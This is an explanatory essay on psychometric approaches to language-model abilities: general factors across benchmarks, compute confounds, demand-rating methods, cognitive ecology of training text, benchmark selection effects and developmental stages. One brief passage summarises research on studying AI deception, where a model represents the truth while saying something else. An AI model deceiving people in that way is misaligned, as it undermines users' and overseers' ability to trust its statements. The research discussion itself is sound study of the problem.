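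Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, partly by comparing the models' names. They expected the tests to form four groups from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields). That structure failed because some of the estimated variances were negative, which is impossible. HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense that they had classed as fluid reasoning, correlated at .95 with a reading test but at only .58 with GSM8K, which they had put in the same group as HellaSwag. They settled on a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading combined.

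The 12 tests correlated at .73 on average, well above the average in humans. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because a model can answer thousands of items without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable. But nine of the 12 tests came from the same multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, and Campbell and Fiske pointed out that tests correlate partly because they share a method. None of the 12 tested spatial abilities, which human test batteries usually cover.

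A strong factor can therefore partly reflect which tests the researchers chose. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle test that psychologists use to measure fluid reasoning. Scores on the picture version were almost unrelated to the models' average on ordinary benchmarks (a correlation of .09). Ten models give only a rough estimate, but the result suggests that the benchmarks behind a one-factor result may leave out abilities that would have produced a second factor.

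### The rise and fall of a factor

Krakauer asked whether the general factor in models has changed over time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58 percent of the scores are missing. Only 19 models have complete results on the main battery of five benchmarks, which includes MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test. Krakauer used principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores rather than latent variables with separate errors. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

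Krakauer removed the part of each score that the release date predicted, to allow for general improvement between model generations. The first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variance.

Krakauer then compared two periods. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 percent among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all relied on larger models and more data, and then began to specialise, for instance in long chains of reasoning or in programming.

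This may be right, but seven models are very few. A separate test found a break in early 2024, but consecutive values in the series it used share all but one of their models, and Krakauer warns against reading much into the result. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, so range restriction near the top of the tests may have weakened the correlations. After September 2024, the first component's share of the variance fell to 64 percent on a battery of four benchmarks, but that figure comes from only four models. Krakauer suspects that a second dimension is emerging that separates models that reason at length from those that mainly recall facts, but no second component passed parallel analysis in any group of models large enough for it.

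Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After removing the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain one skill partly at the expense of another. But removing the component would produce a similar average even if no model ever gave up any skill for another. The component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so the five remainders for each model add up to about zero. If one is positive, the others must be negative on average, and if all five have similar variance, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics with graduate-level science (.59) and GSM8K with programming (.53), are more informative.

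### How training compute can imitate an ability

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Imagine two skills with nothing in common except that both improve with compute:

skill A = compute + noise A

skill B = compute + noise B

The two noises are independent of each other and of compute. Across all models, compute has a variance of 4 and each noise a variance of 1. The covariance of the skills is 4, because compute is all they share, and each skill has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Their correlation is therefore

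r = 4 / 5 = 0.8

Among models trained with the same amount of compute, the shared part does not vary, so the correlation is 0. A model that is unusually good at A for its compute is no more likely than the others to be good at B.

Five such skills would give a first component that accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 84 percent of the variance, close to Krakauer's 90 percent. If the variance of the models' compute then fell from 4 to 2, the correlations would fall to 2/3 and the first component's share to 73 percent. A decline like the one Krakauer found could therefore occur without any developer specialising, if models released within a few months of one another differ less in scale.

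Compute might raise scores by acting through a general ability inside the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" world, where this is true, from a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve scores only by raising it. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Large budgets would raise every score in both worlds, so the correlations would look much the same.

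A researcher could test these explanations by training one model further on mathematics and checking whether it also gets better at reading contracts. It should if a general ability underlies both skills, but not if their scores are correlated only because of how existing models happened to be developed. Burnell and colleagues found a hint that scores don't all rise together. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of .44) but lower on language modelling (−.50). However, this was a comparison of existing models, which also differed in other ways.

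Many leaderboard models are derived from the same earlier models, which is another shared cause of their scores. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* accounts for this in an analysis of more than 1,500 models. It reports a causal chain from general problem solving to instruction following to mathematical reasoning. The direction of the chain depends on statistical assumptions, because leaderboard scores don't show what happens when someone changes one of a model's abilities.

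### When prediction is enough

A buyer may not care what causes the factor if it predicts how a model will do on a new task. Employers have used intelligence tests this way for decades while psychologists argued about what *g* is. In the compute example, the average of five skills would correlate at .87 with a sixth, although the six have only compute in common. That average could be very useful to anyone choosing from a wide range of models.

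Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. They used these components and the results of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on other, more complex tasks, and did so better than predictions based on compute or the number of parameters. A general factor can also save money, because a few well-chosen tests may predict the results of dozens. Another advantage, which Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, is that a latent variable model gives more weight to items that are more informative about the ability, whereas a plain leaderboard average treats all items as interchangeable.

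But the cause of the correlation matters once conditions change. In the compute example, the average of five skills is useless for choosing among models of equal compute, as buyers with a fixed budget often must. It would also mislead a buyer about a small model trained heavily on the five tested skills, because its sixth skill would still be limited by its compute. If a general ability produced the scores, the average would be a safer guide to the sixth skill.

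### Separating scale from ability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate three things that an ordinary benchmark score mixes together: the model's size, its abilities, and errors that belong to one test, such as confusing instructions. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out size. The principal components that Ruan and colleagues used leave out error, so any quirk of a benchmark becomes part of the supposed ability. Kearns combined two equations:

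ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = loadings × abilities + error

Here w is how much an ability grows with size, and the remainder is how far a model is above or below the level expected for its size. Kearns also stretched the scale of the scores near its ends. Accuracy can't go above 100 percent or, on multiple-choice questions, stay far below the level of guessing, so a one-point gain near either limit represents more improvement than one in the middle.

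The data were the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Its tasks include detecting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking who holds what after a series of swaps. The average rank correlation between tasks was .64, which fell to .48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters.

Size explains part of the pattern, but it isn't clear that the remaining .48 is due to ability. Compute also depends on the amount of training, since developers can train a small model for longer. If the number of parameters and the amount of training each contributed half of the variance of compute in the earlier example, controlling for the number of parameters would still leave the two unrelated skills correlated at 2/3.

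In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, Kearns found one dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. The new model produced two large factors (41 and 36 percent) and a smaller one (14 percent). Kearns describes them roughly as simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgment, and reasoning in many steps, and concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size. This conclusion is doubtful because Kearns also tested a version with the stretched scores but without the equation for size, and it gave almost the same three factors (41, 37 and 14 percent). The dominant factor may therefore have split because of the new scale, not because Kearns took size into account. The three factors also still correlated with size.

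Kearns then tested how well the abilities predict scores on a task not used to estimate them. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the remaining task to model how its scores depend on those abilities, and predicted the top 20 percent.

| Method | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters only | 3.561 |
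| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 |
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |

Kearns's model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between the two averages was not statistically significant (p = .637). About 70 percent of the advantage came from one task about working out when someone was free during the day. The "unseen" tasks came from the same benchmark as the others and had the same multiple-choice format, so the test doesn't show how either method would do on office work.

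The table shows most clearly that size alone predicts poorly. Both other methods cut the error by more than half. So a model's scores on other tasks contain a good deal of information that its parameter count doesn't. That information could reflect a general ability, several narrower ones, or just better training data.

### Scoring AI on the human list of abilities

Researchers can also start from a list of abilities and test each one, rather than apply factor analysis to existing benchmarks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes its list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and each contributes up to 10 percent to the total. GPT-4 scored 27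 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

The profile is more informative than the total. It draws attention to abilities that ordinary benchmarks neglect, such as remembering last week's conversation. The total depends on the decision to weight all ten abilities equally, and by Borsboom's distinction it is an index, not a measurement. A model could score 90 percent and still be unable to learn anything new on the job, which would rule it out for many employers.

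The list of abilities may also not suit language models, because it comes from a human model that groups skills by how they vary together in people. Ilić and Gignac looked for four of these groups in language models and didn't find them. Kearns likewise argues that researchers can't transfer the whole human model to machines without distorting it. Unless a test measures the same ability in the same way in people and language models (measurement invariance), equal scores need not mean equal ability.

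A low score for "working memory" can mean different things for a person and a model. In tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can't contain one. People found it hardest to remember what they had already opened, and scored about .98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from .631 to .989 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures. A person with a low score would have forgotten something, whereas a model would have failed to use information it had been given.

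Ilić and Gignac object to this use of "general intelligence" for a different reason. In people, the general factor is a pattern of correlations that appears among weak and strong performers alike. By that standard, a group of quite poor models could show general intelligence, and reaching the level of an educated adult is irrelevant.

Someone can accept most of this and still defend the definition. A decathlon combines scores for running and throwing without assuming that they depend on one ability, and a checklist of what educated adults can do is useful even if the items group differently in machines. This defence works as long as people use the total only to track progress, but it doesn't justify using GPT-5's score of 57 percent to predict how it will do at a particular job.

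### Rating what each item demands

Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed their method for that kind of prediction. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, they describe tasks and models on the same scales. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* gives the method's name as ADeLe, for AI Evaluation with Demand Levels. It has four steps:

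1. The researchers write a rubric for each of 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning about quantities, attention, or knowledge of a scientific field. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the item makes no such demand, to 5 and above.
2. A language model reads every test item and rates it on all 18 scales.
3. The models under study answer the items. For each scale, the researchers plot a model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
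4. A statistical program learns from these results how the 18 ratings of an item relate to a given model's success. It can then estimate the chance of success on a new item from its ratings alone.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in reasoning about quantities but only 2 in attention. It will do well on GSM8K, whose short word problems demand little attention. Finding the one wrong figure in a 60-line invoice might require only level 1 in reasoning about quantities but level 4 in attention, so the model will probably fail. An average score over many benchmarks or a single general factor would hide this weakness.

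Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They predicted results on single items better than two kinds of program that use only the item's text, without ratings. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not been trained on, which are the cases a buyer cares about. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reported an accuracy of about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeed, because always predicting success would be 80 percent accurate for a model that succeeds on 80 percent of items.

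The ratings also have weaknesses. A rubric written by people may miss what makes an item hard for a machine, such as the way the software splits long numbers into tokens. Demands also tend to occur together. If nearly all items that need advanced knowledge also need long reasoning, the data can't show which one a model lacks, although predictions for similar items may still be good. Accurate predictions also don't prove that the 18 names are right, just as predicting sweating didn't prove that Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test measured anxiety.

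Still, the company can test a demand profile's predictions within a day by having a hundred of its own invoices rated and comparing the predicted failures with the real ones. The comparison would show whether the scales cover what its work requires.

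## What AI systems are adapted to

A rubric like ADeLe's can miss what makes an item hard for a model, and testers often discover the difficulty only by experimenting, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did by adding irrelevant clauses. With a theory of what shaped a system, testers might be able to predict such weaknesses, as biologists sometimes can for animals. *Cognitive ecology* is the study of how a system's cognition fits the environments that shaped it and those it acts in. Two groups of researchers use the term for rather different work.

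### Two traditions of cognitive ecology

Behavioural ecologists explain an animal's cognition by the problems its environment poses. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds in the ground each year and finds them again months later. Its relatives the scrub jays depend much less on stored seeds. If a species' memory is adapted to its needs, nutcrackers should remember places better than scrub jays, and Balda and Kamil (1989) found that they did.

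The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins used the same name for the study of cognition spread across people and tools. He watched the crew of a US Navy ship work out the ship's position near land. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another recorded them, and another drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position. Nobody did the whole calculation, and drawing on the chart took the place of trigonometry. Tests of each sailor's memory and mathematics would have been a poor measure of how well the crew could navigate.

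A behavioural ecologist would ask what problems an AI system's training posed, and what strengths and weaknesses to expect as a result. A follower of Hutchins would first ask what counts as the system. If a program turns a scanned invoice into text, a model checks the total and a clerk approves the result, the company cares about the combined error rate of all three. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, the models could often identify the right condition, but their users failed to name it. A theory of the models' training could explain their success, but explaining the users' failure also requires studying their conversations with the models.

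### Tinbergen's four questions

The biologist Niko Tinbergen argued in 1963 that fully explaining a behaviour requires answering four questions: what mechanism produces it, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved. All four answers can be true at once. A bird may sing in spring because its hormones change, because it learned the song from adults, because singing attracts mates, and because its ancestors sang.

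In *Machine Behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed asking the same four questions about machines. The table applies them to a model that uses an irrelevant number in a GSM8K problem. The last two answers are guesses.

| Question | In an animal | In a machine | Using an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Nerves and hormones | Program, parameters and input | The extra clause disrupts the planning stage, at least in one Llama model |
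| Development | Growth and learning | Training | Nobody has traced when the habit appears |
| Function | Survival and reproduction | Usefulness to the people who build or use it | Using every number usually works on school problems |
| Evolution | Descent from ancestors | Reuse of designs, code and data | Developers train many models on similar problems |

The analogy with animals leaves open whether training corresponds to an animal's lifetime or to the evolution of its species. McCoy and colleagues compare training to the problems a species evolved to solve. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) instead treats each training run as the development of an individual, and the succession of models that developers copy, modify or abandon as evolution. The environment that models are adapted to is therefore the training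 text in McCoy and colleagues' comparison, and the benchmarks and customers that determine which models survive in Dalla Riva's.

### Errors that follow from predicting text

McCoy and colleagues expected that learning to predict the next word would still affect how models perform when people use them for other purposes, much as descent from four-legged ancestors is one reason people get back pain. They therefore predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally complex tasks that are rare. They also predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer.

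They derive the second prediction from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When a model decodes a secret message, P(input | output) is how well a candidate sentence fits the message, and P(output) is how common that sentence is. For someone who knows the code perfectly, every wrong sentence has a fit of zero, so it doesn't matter how common it is. But models rarely know the code that exactly. If the right sentence fits 90 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more common, the wrong one comes out 1,000 / 90 ≈ 11 times more probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

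"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. Of the 25 possible shifts, it decoded more than 3 percent of messages only with 1, 3 and 13. Asked to decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers, and a shift of 13 is common because people in online forums use it to hide the answers to puzzles.

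| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | 39% | The same, but adding -uv instead of -ay | 13% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82 percent) and descending order (80 percent), which suggests that sorting in reverse is not simply harder. In a large public collection of web text, alphabetical order is about 150 times more common than reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common.

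To test the second prediction, McCoy and colleagues took sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. When GPT-4 had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it succeeded 97 percent of the time if the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 53 percent if it was a shuffled one. Its accuracy at decoding a shift cipher with a shift of 13 fell from 51 to 13 percent. Unlikely input affected accuracy less, as they had also predicted.

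These results support the theory, though they don't show that next-word prediction is the only cause. People also do better at what they have practised and misread unusual words as familiar ones. The theory's main advantage is that testers can use it to choose what to compare. Without it, few people would have thought to compare shifts of 2 and 3. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, so a prompt that raises scores on both the easier and harder tasks doesn't refute them.

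### What newer models show

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in 2024, was an early test of whether training for reasoning removes these effects. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that it reduced them but did not remove them. On the original pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 did about equally well on both. But when all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, which makes sorting harder, it was better at alphabetical than at reverse order. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers, which was close to GPT-4's best result, to 92 percent for the most likely.

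Accuracy can also hide the effect. o1 got 100 percent of acronyms formed from first letters right and 99.9 percent of those formed from second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second kind. A company that pays by the token would therefore pay more for the second kind, which the benchmark score doesn't show.

Rare programming languages still lowered models' scores sharply in early 2026. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) sets 80 programming problems that the best models, such as GPT-5.4, solved completely in Python and JavaScript. In languages invented mainly as jokes or puzzles, the best result was 11.2 percent. These languages are also deliberately awkward to use, so rarity can't account for the whole drop. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reported that the scores of six coding agents on the same benchmark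 varied widely. In each of four such languages, the best score was between 98.8 and 100 percent, and the worst was between 2.5 and 31.3 percent.

Counting has remained a weakness for longer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models how many identical items a list contained. In half of the measurements, the model lost count at 50 items or fewer, and the best model reached 627. Turning on reasoning didn't change the median. Many wrong answers were round numbers. Similarly, in 2023 GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly 97 percent of the time but 29 letters only 17 percent of the time, and 30 is more common in text. One recent model could count up to 89 items when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when the rare symbol § did. McCoy's theory predicts both patterns. But people who lose count also guess round numbers, and the theory doesn't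 explain why counting fails so suddenly.

### Levels of analysis

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places this approach in a wider framework, the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying minds and brains. At the computational level, researchers ask what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. At the algorithmic level, they ask what steps and representations it uses. At the implementation level, they ask what physical parts carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds prices (computational), uses a procedure such as carrying digits (algorithmic), and runs on gears or circuits (implementation).

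Researchers know the computational problem of a language model unusually well because its developers wrote down the training objective, while there is no such record of what the nutcracker evolved to do. At the computational level, Ku and colleagues also compare models with ideal standards, such as the rule that the probabilities that something will happen and that it won't should add up to 1. GPT-4's estimates deviated systematically from such rules, in ways that resembled people's errors. Researchers still have to explain such deviations at the algorithmic level.

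He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend the same three levels for studying deception by AI. Researchers would have to define what counts as lying and when lying is advantageous, find out how the model represents the truth while saying something else, and locate the components involved. They note that most work so far has examined the components, and much less has examined what the behaviour is for.

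Marr's levels help researchers sort their questions, but they don't predict anything by themselves. The prediction that a shift of 2 would be hard came from a specific claim about training text. An objective also doesn't determine a unique solution, since two models could predict text equally well by different methods. Only research at the algorithmic level could distinguish those methods.

### Models as cultural technologies

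The psychologist Alison Gopnik and several colleagues doubt that AI systems should be compared with animals. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik argued in 2023 that language models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which help people pass on what others have learned. Gopnik has said that asking whether such a model is intelligent is like asking whether a library is. On this view, a high score on a reasoning test shows how well the model gives access to human reasoning, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the model itself can reason.

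The political scientist Henry Farrell, who wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with Gopnik and two others, explains the reasoning in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* Children learn about the world by experimenting on it. A language model learns from text about the world, so nothing corrects it when it is wrong about the world. It should therefore be good at passing on knowledge and bad at discovering new causes. In one of the 2023 tests, the task was to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot, because they could trace its round base. The models of the time chose it less often.

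Systems that act and learn by trial are the main difficulty for this view. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Language models learn in a similar way through reinforcement learning. When a model is rewarded during training for writing programs that work, it learns from what the programs do, which no one has written down for it. The coding agents that mastered unfamiliar languages also adapted within a single session. Some used metaprogramming, writing a program that writes the required program.

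The claim that models only pass on human knowledge is therefore too strong wherever a computer can check the result of an attempt, as it can with code, games and formal proofs. It is more plausible where checking requires doing something in the physical world, such as testing a drug, because a model can't do that unless people connect it to a laboratory. A system that learns by trial may also choose to try different things than people would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5 chose different learning goals than people did when both could choose their own. The models' choices weren't necessarily worse, but a theory of what models are adapted to would have to explain them.

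### Which distinctions text prediction preserves

If a model knows the world only through text, it would help to know which facts about the world it must pick up in order to predict text well. Dalla Riva's theorem gives an exact answer for an ideal predictor. The world can be in various states, and the state affects which words come next. A model *merges* two states if it treats them as the same. The lowest average prediction error it can then reach is

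loss = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

Y is the next token, C the text before it, W the true state, and X the category the model puts that state in. H is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for someone who knows the state. I is the information about the next token that the model loses by putting different states in the same category. This loss is zero only if those states lead to the same predictions in practically every context that occurs in training.

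Suppose there are two equally common kinds of invoice, those whose total includes tax and those whose total doesn't. In nearly all text about invoices, the kind makes no difference to the next token. But in one context the next token is "yes" with a probability of 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second, and otherwise it is "no". A model that knows the kind faces an uncertainty of

−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

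A model that merges the two kinds can only give "yes" a probability of one half, which leaves an uncertainty of 1 bit. Merging therefore adds 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of uncertainty whenever this context occurs. If the context makes up 1 percent of the training text, the average increase is about 0.005 bits, and training hardly penalises merging. If a company asks this question in half of its uses of the model, the average increase is 0.27 bits, fifty times as much. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the weakness if their items required telling the two kinds apart as rarely as the training text does.

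An ideal predictor would keep the distinction even to save 0.005 bits. Real models have limited capacity, so Dalla Riva also considers adding a penalty, β, to the prediction loss for every bit of detail in the model's categories. Telling two equally common kinds of invoice apart takes 1 bit of detail, so it lowers the total only if it saves more than β. If β is 0.01, a model would drop the distinction when the context made up 1 percent of training, but keep it at 2 percent, where it saves 0.0106 bits. Nobody can measure β in a real model, and Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training minimises this total. But *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When researchers added artificial tasks to the training text at controlled frequencies, larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not.

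The theory also gives two reasons why a model might get the invoice question wrong. The model may treat the two kinds alike in every possible context, in which case no prompt can make it tell them apart while its parameters stay fixed. Or it may distinguish them in some contexts but fail to use the distinction in this one, in which case writing out intermediate steps may help. Finding one prompt that works therefore shows that the model can distinguish the two kinds, while failure with every prompt tried so far is weaker evidence that it can't.

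Dalla Riva's experiments used very small models trained on a few books. Models trained on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in English, French and German made larger errors on Italian and Finnish, and still larger ones on the undeciphered Voynich manuscript. Almost any theory would predict that, so a more informative experiment used program code, in which brackets have to match. Models trained on code without its brackets couldn't tell correctly nested brackets from scrambled ones. When a tenth of the code kept its brackets, the models could, although nobody had labelled any examples as correct or scrambled. This supports the idea that models learn whatever distinctions a text depends on by predicting the text, but it doesn't show how well the equations describe a model with billions of parameters.

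### Environments that are hard to describe

All these theories need a description of the environment, and nobody outside the developer has a complete one for current systems. McCoy and colleagues had to use public collections of web text in place of GPT-4's undisclosed training data. In those collections, a shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 was better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's data may have contained a different mix of documents. That is possible, but the theory becomes hard to refute if researchers can explain every surprise by a difference in data they can't see. *Why Larger Models Learn More* added tasks at known frequencies to an open model's training text, which avoids the problem, but only for that model.

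A model also goes through several training environments, one after another. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues left instruction training out of their analysis because it was much shorter than training on text. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but after testing o1 they concluded that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation the system has undergone. Different environments can also favour different answers. On a forum, the likely answer to a hard question may be a confident guess, while later training may reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know. When a model guesses an invoice total, an outsider can't easily tell which stage of training the guess came from. It would help to compare the model before and after each stage and to know the order in which its abilities appeared, but developers often release only the final version.

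The environment also changes because of the models. People publish text that models have written, and later models train on it. Dalla Riva compares this to how animals alter their surroundings, as beavers do by building dams, but leaves the resulting feedback out of the theory.

Tools and memory make it harder to say what the system is. Dalla Riva treats a tool as a better way of using the distinctions that a fixed model already makes. This works for a calculator, which only processes what the model gives it, but less well for a search engine or a file of notes from earlier sessions, which can supply a distinction that the model's parameters lack. If the invoice model can look up whether a supplier's totals include tax, it no longer matters much that its training text rarely included this information. The system then consists of the model and the supplier records, and its environment includes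 whoever keeps those records up to date. This is consistent with Hutchins's view, but it means that a theory of the training text can explain only part of what the system does.

### Benchmarks as part of the environment

Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks and keep the versions that score well, so benchmarks help shape the systems they are supposed to measure. Dalla Riva describes two environments, one made of text and one made of evaluations, and argues that selection by evaluation can preserve distinctions that text prediction alone would lose. The argument depends on new models inheriting much from successful older ones and on the evaluations staying roughly the same for a while. Dalla Riva acknowledges that the commercial market may not meet these conditions.

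Selecting for performance on one task does not necessarily improve general ability, as breeding experiments with rats showed. In the 1920s and 1930s the psychologist Robert Tryon bred separate lines of rats for good and poor performance in one kind of maze. After several generations, the "bright" line made far fewer errors than the "dull" line. In 1949 Lloyd Searle tested both lines on a range of other tasks and found that the bright rats were not better at everything. Tryon had selected for success in his maze, which depended on more than a general ability to learn.

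*Training on the Test Task* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, studies the corresponding effect in language models. This effect is broader than contamination. A developer can leave out every test item and still add plenty of school mathematics or multiple-choice questions to the training data because benchmarks use them. This isn't cheating and may make the model more useful, but it makes comparisons misleading because one model may have had far more practice than another.

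One study compared more than fifty models released before and after November 2023. On GSM8K and MMLU, the newer models did better than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. This suggests that much of the apparent progress at a given amount of computation came from preparation for this kind of test. Models could still have been improving overall, because developers were also using more computation.

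Something similar may have happened in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC puzzles that consists of small interactive games. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8 percent. On Witness, an independent set of puzzles that developers had not seen, Claude Opus 5 only tied with two other leading models, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. According to the paper, this is consistent with training on similar games. But the two benchmarks may also require partly different abilities, so the result is only suggestive.

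Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that an influential benchmark may in time measure familiarity with its own structure more than the ability it was built for. They recommend tests that change constantly, with new scenarios generated by a program and questions that depend on earlier answers. New scenarios make it useless to memorise items, but developers can still train models on the same program's output, so the models eventually become familiar with the kind of task too. A benchmark is most informative about an ability before developers start using it to choose between models. The company's own invoices have this advantage, because no developer has selected a model for doing well on them.

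## How abilities develop in AI systems

The company with the invoices can't safely test only the hard cases, though doing so would save time. A model that can find the one wrong figure in a 60-line invoice may still copy the date incorrectly. We could reasonably expect a human applicant who can do the first task to manage the second, because we know roughly the order in which people learn things. Development is one of Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour, and researchers have only begun to answer it for AI systems.

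### What age and order add to a human test

An age norm records how children of a given age typically perform. If a six-year-old solves as many problems as the average eight-year-old, an examiner will expect the child to have other abilities typical of eight-year-olds.

The psychologist Jean Piaget went further and proposed that all children pass through the same four stages. Infants learn that an object still exists when they can't see it. From about 7 to 11, children learn conservation, for example that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount. From about 12, they can reason about abstract ideas and hypothetical situations. Later research found that children's development doesn't fit the stages so neatly. A child may understand conservation in one task but not in another, and most children can work out what someone else believes by the age of 4 or 5, earlier than Piaget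 thought.

Some hard skills also contain simpler ones. A child who multiplies 23 by 14 on paper must be able to add, because the method includes addition.

This lets an examiner infer skills that nobody tested. Suppose that 38 of the 40 children who pass a hard test also pass an easier one. An examiner who sees another child pass the hard test can be about 95 percent sure that the child has the easier skill. But that figure comes from children, and nobody will know the figure for language models until many models have taken both tests.

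*CogLM* (2024), a test of 1,220 questions based on Piaget's theory, places GPT-4 at the level of a 20-year-old. This level is not an age norm, so it doesn't imply that GPT-4 can do everything younger people can. On a later test with pictures, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 43 percent of the questions about what another person can see, compared with 92 percent for people.

### Four things called development

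Researchers use the word "development" for four kinds of change in AI systems.

| Kind of development | What changes | What researchers can observe |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The parameters of one network | Scores and internal activity at successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model |
| Growth in model size | The network itself, since each size is a separate model | Scores of finished models of different sizes |
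| Post-training | The parameters of an already trained network, now adjusted for a different goal | The model before and after |
| Learning within a conversation | Only the text in the prompt | Answers as the prompt gains examples or corrections |

Researchers can track how one model develops over time, as they would a child, only during its training run and post-training. Comparing a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 7 billion can't show how either learned, because the larger model didn't develop from the smaller one. What a model learns in a conversation is lost afterwards unless a program saves it.

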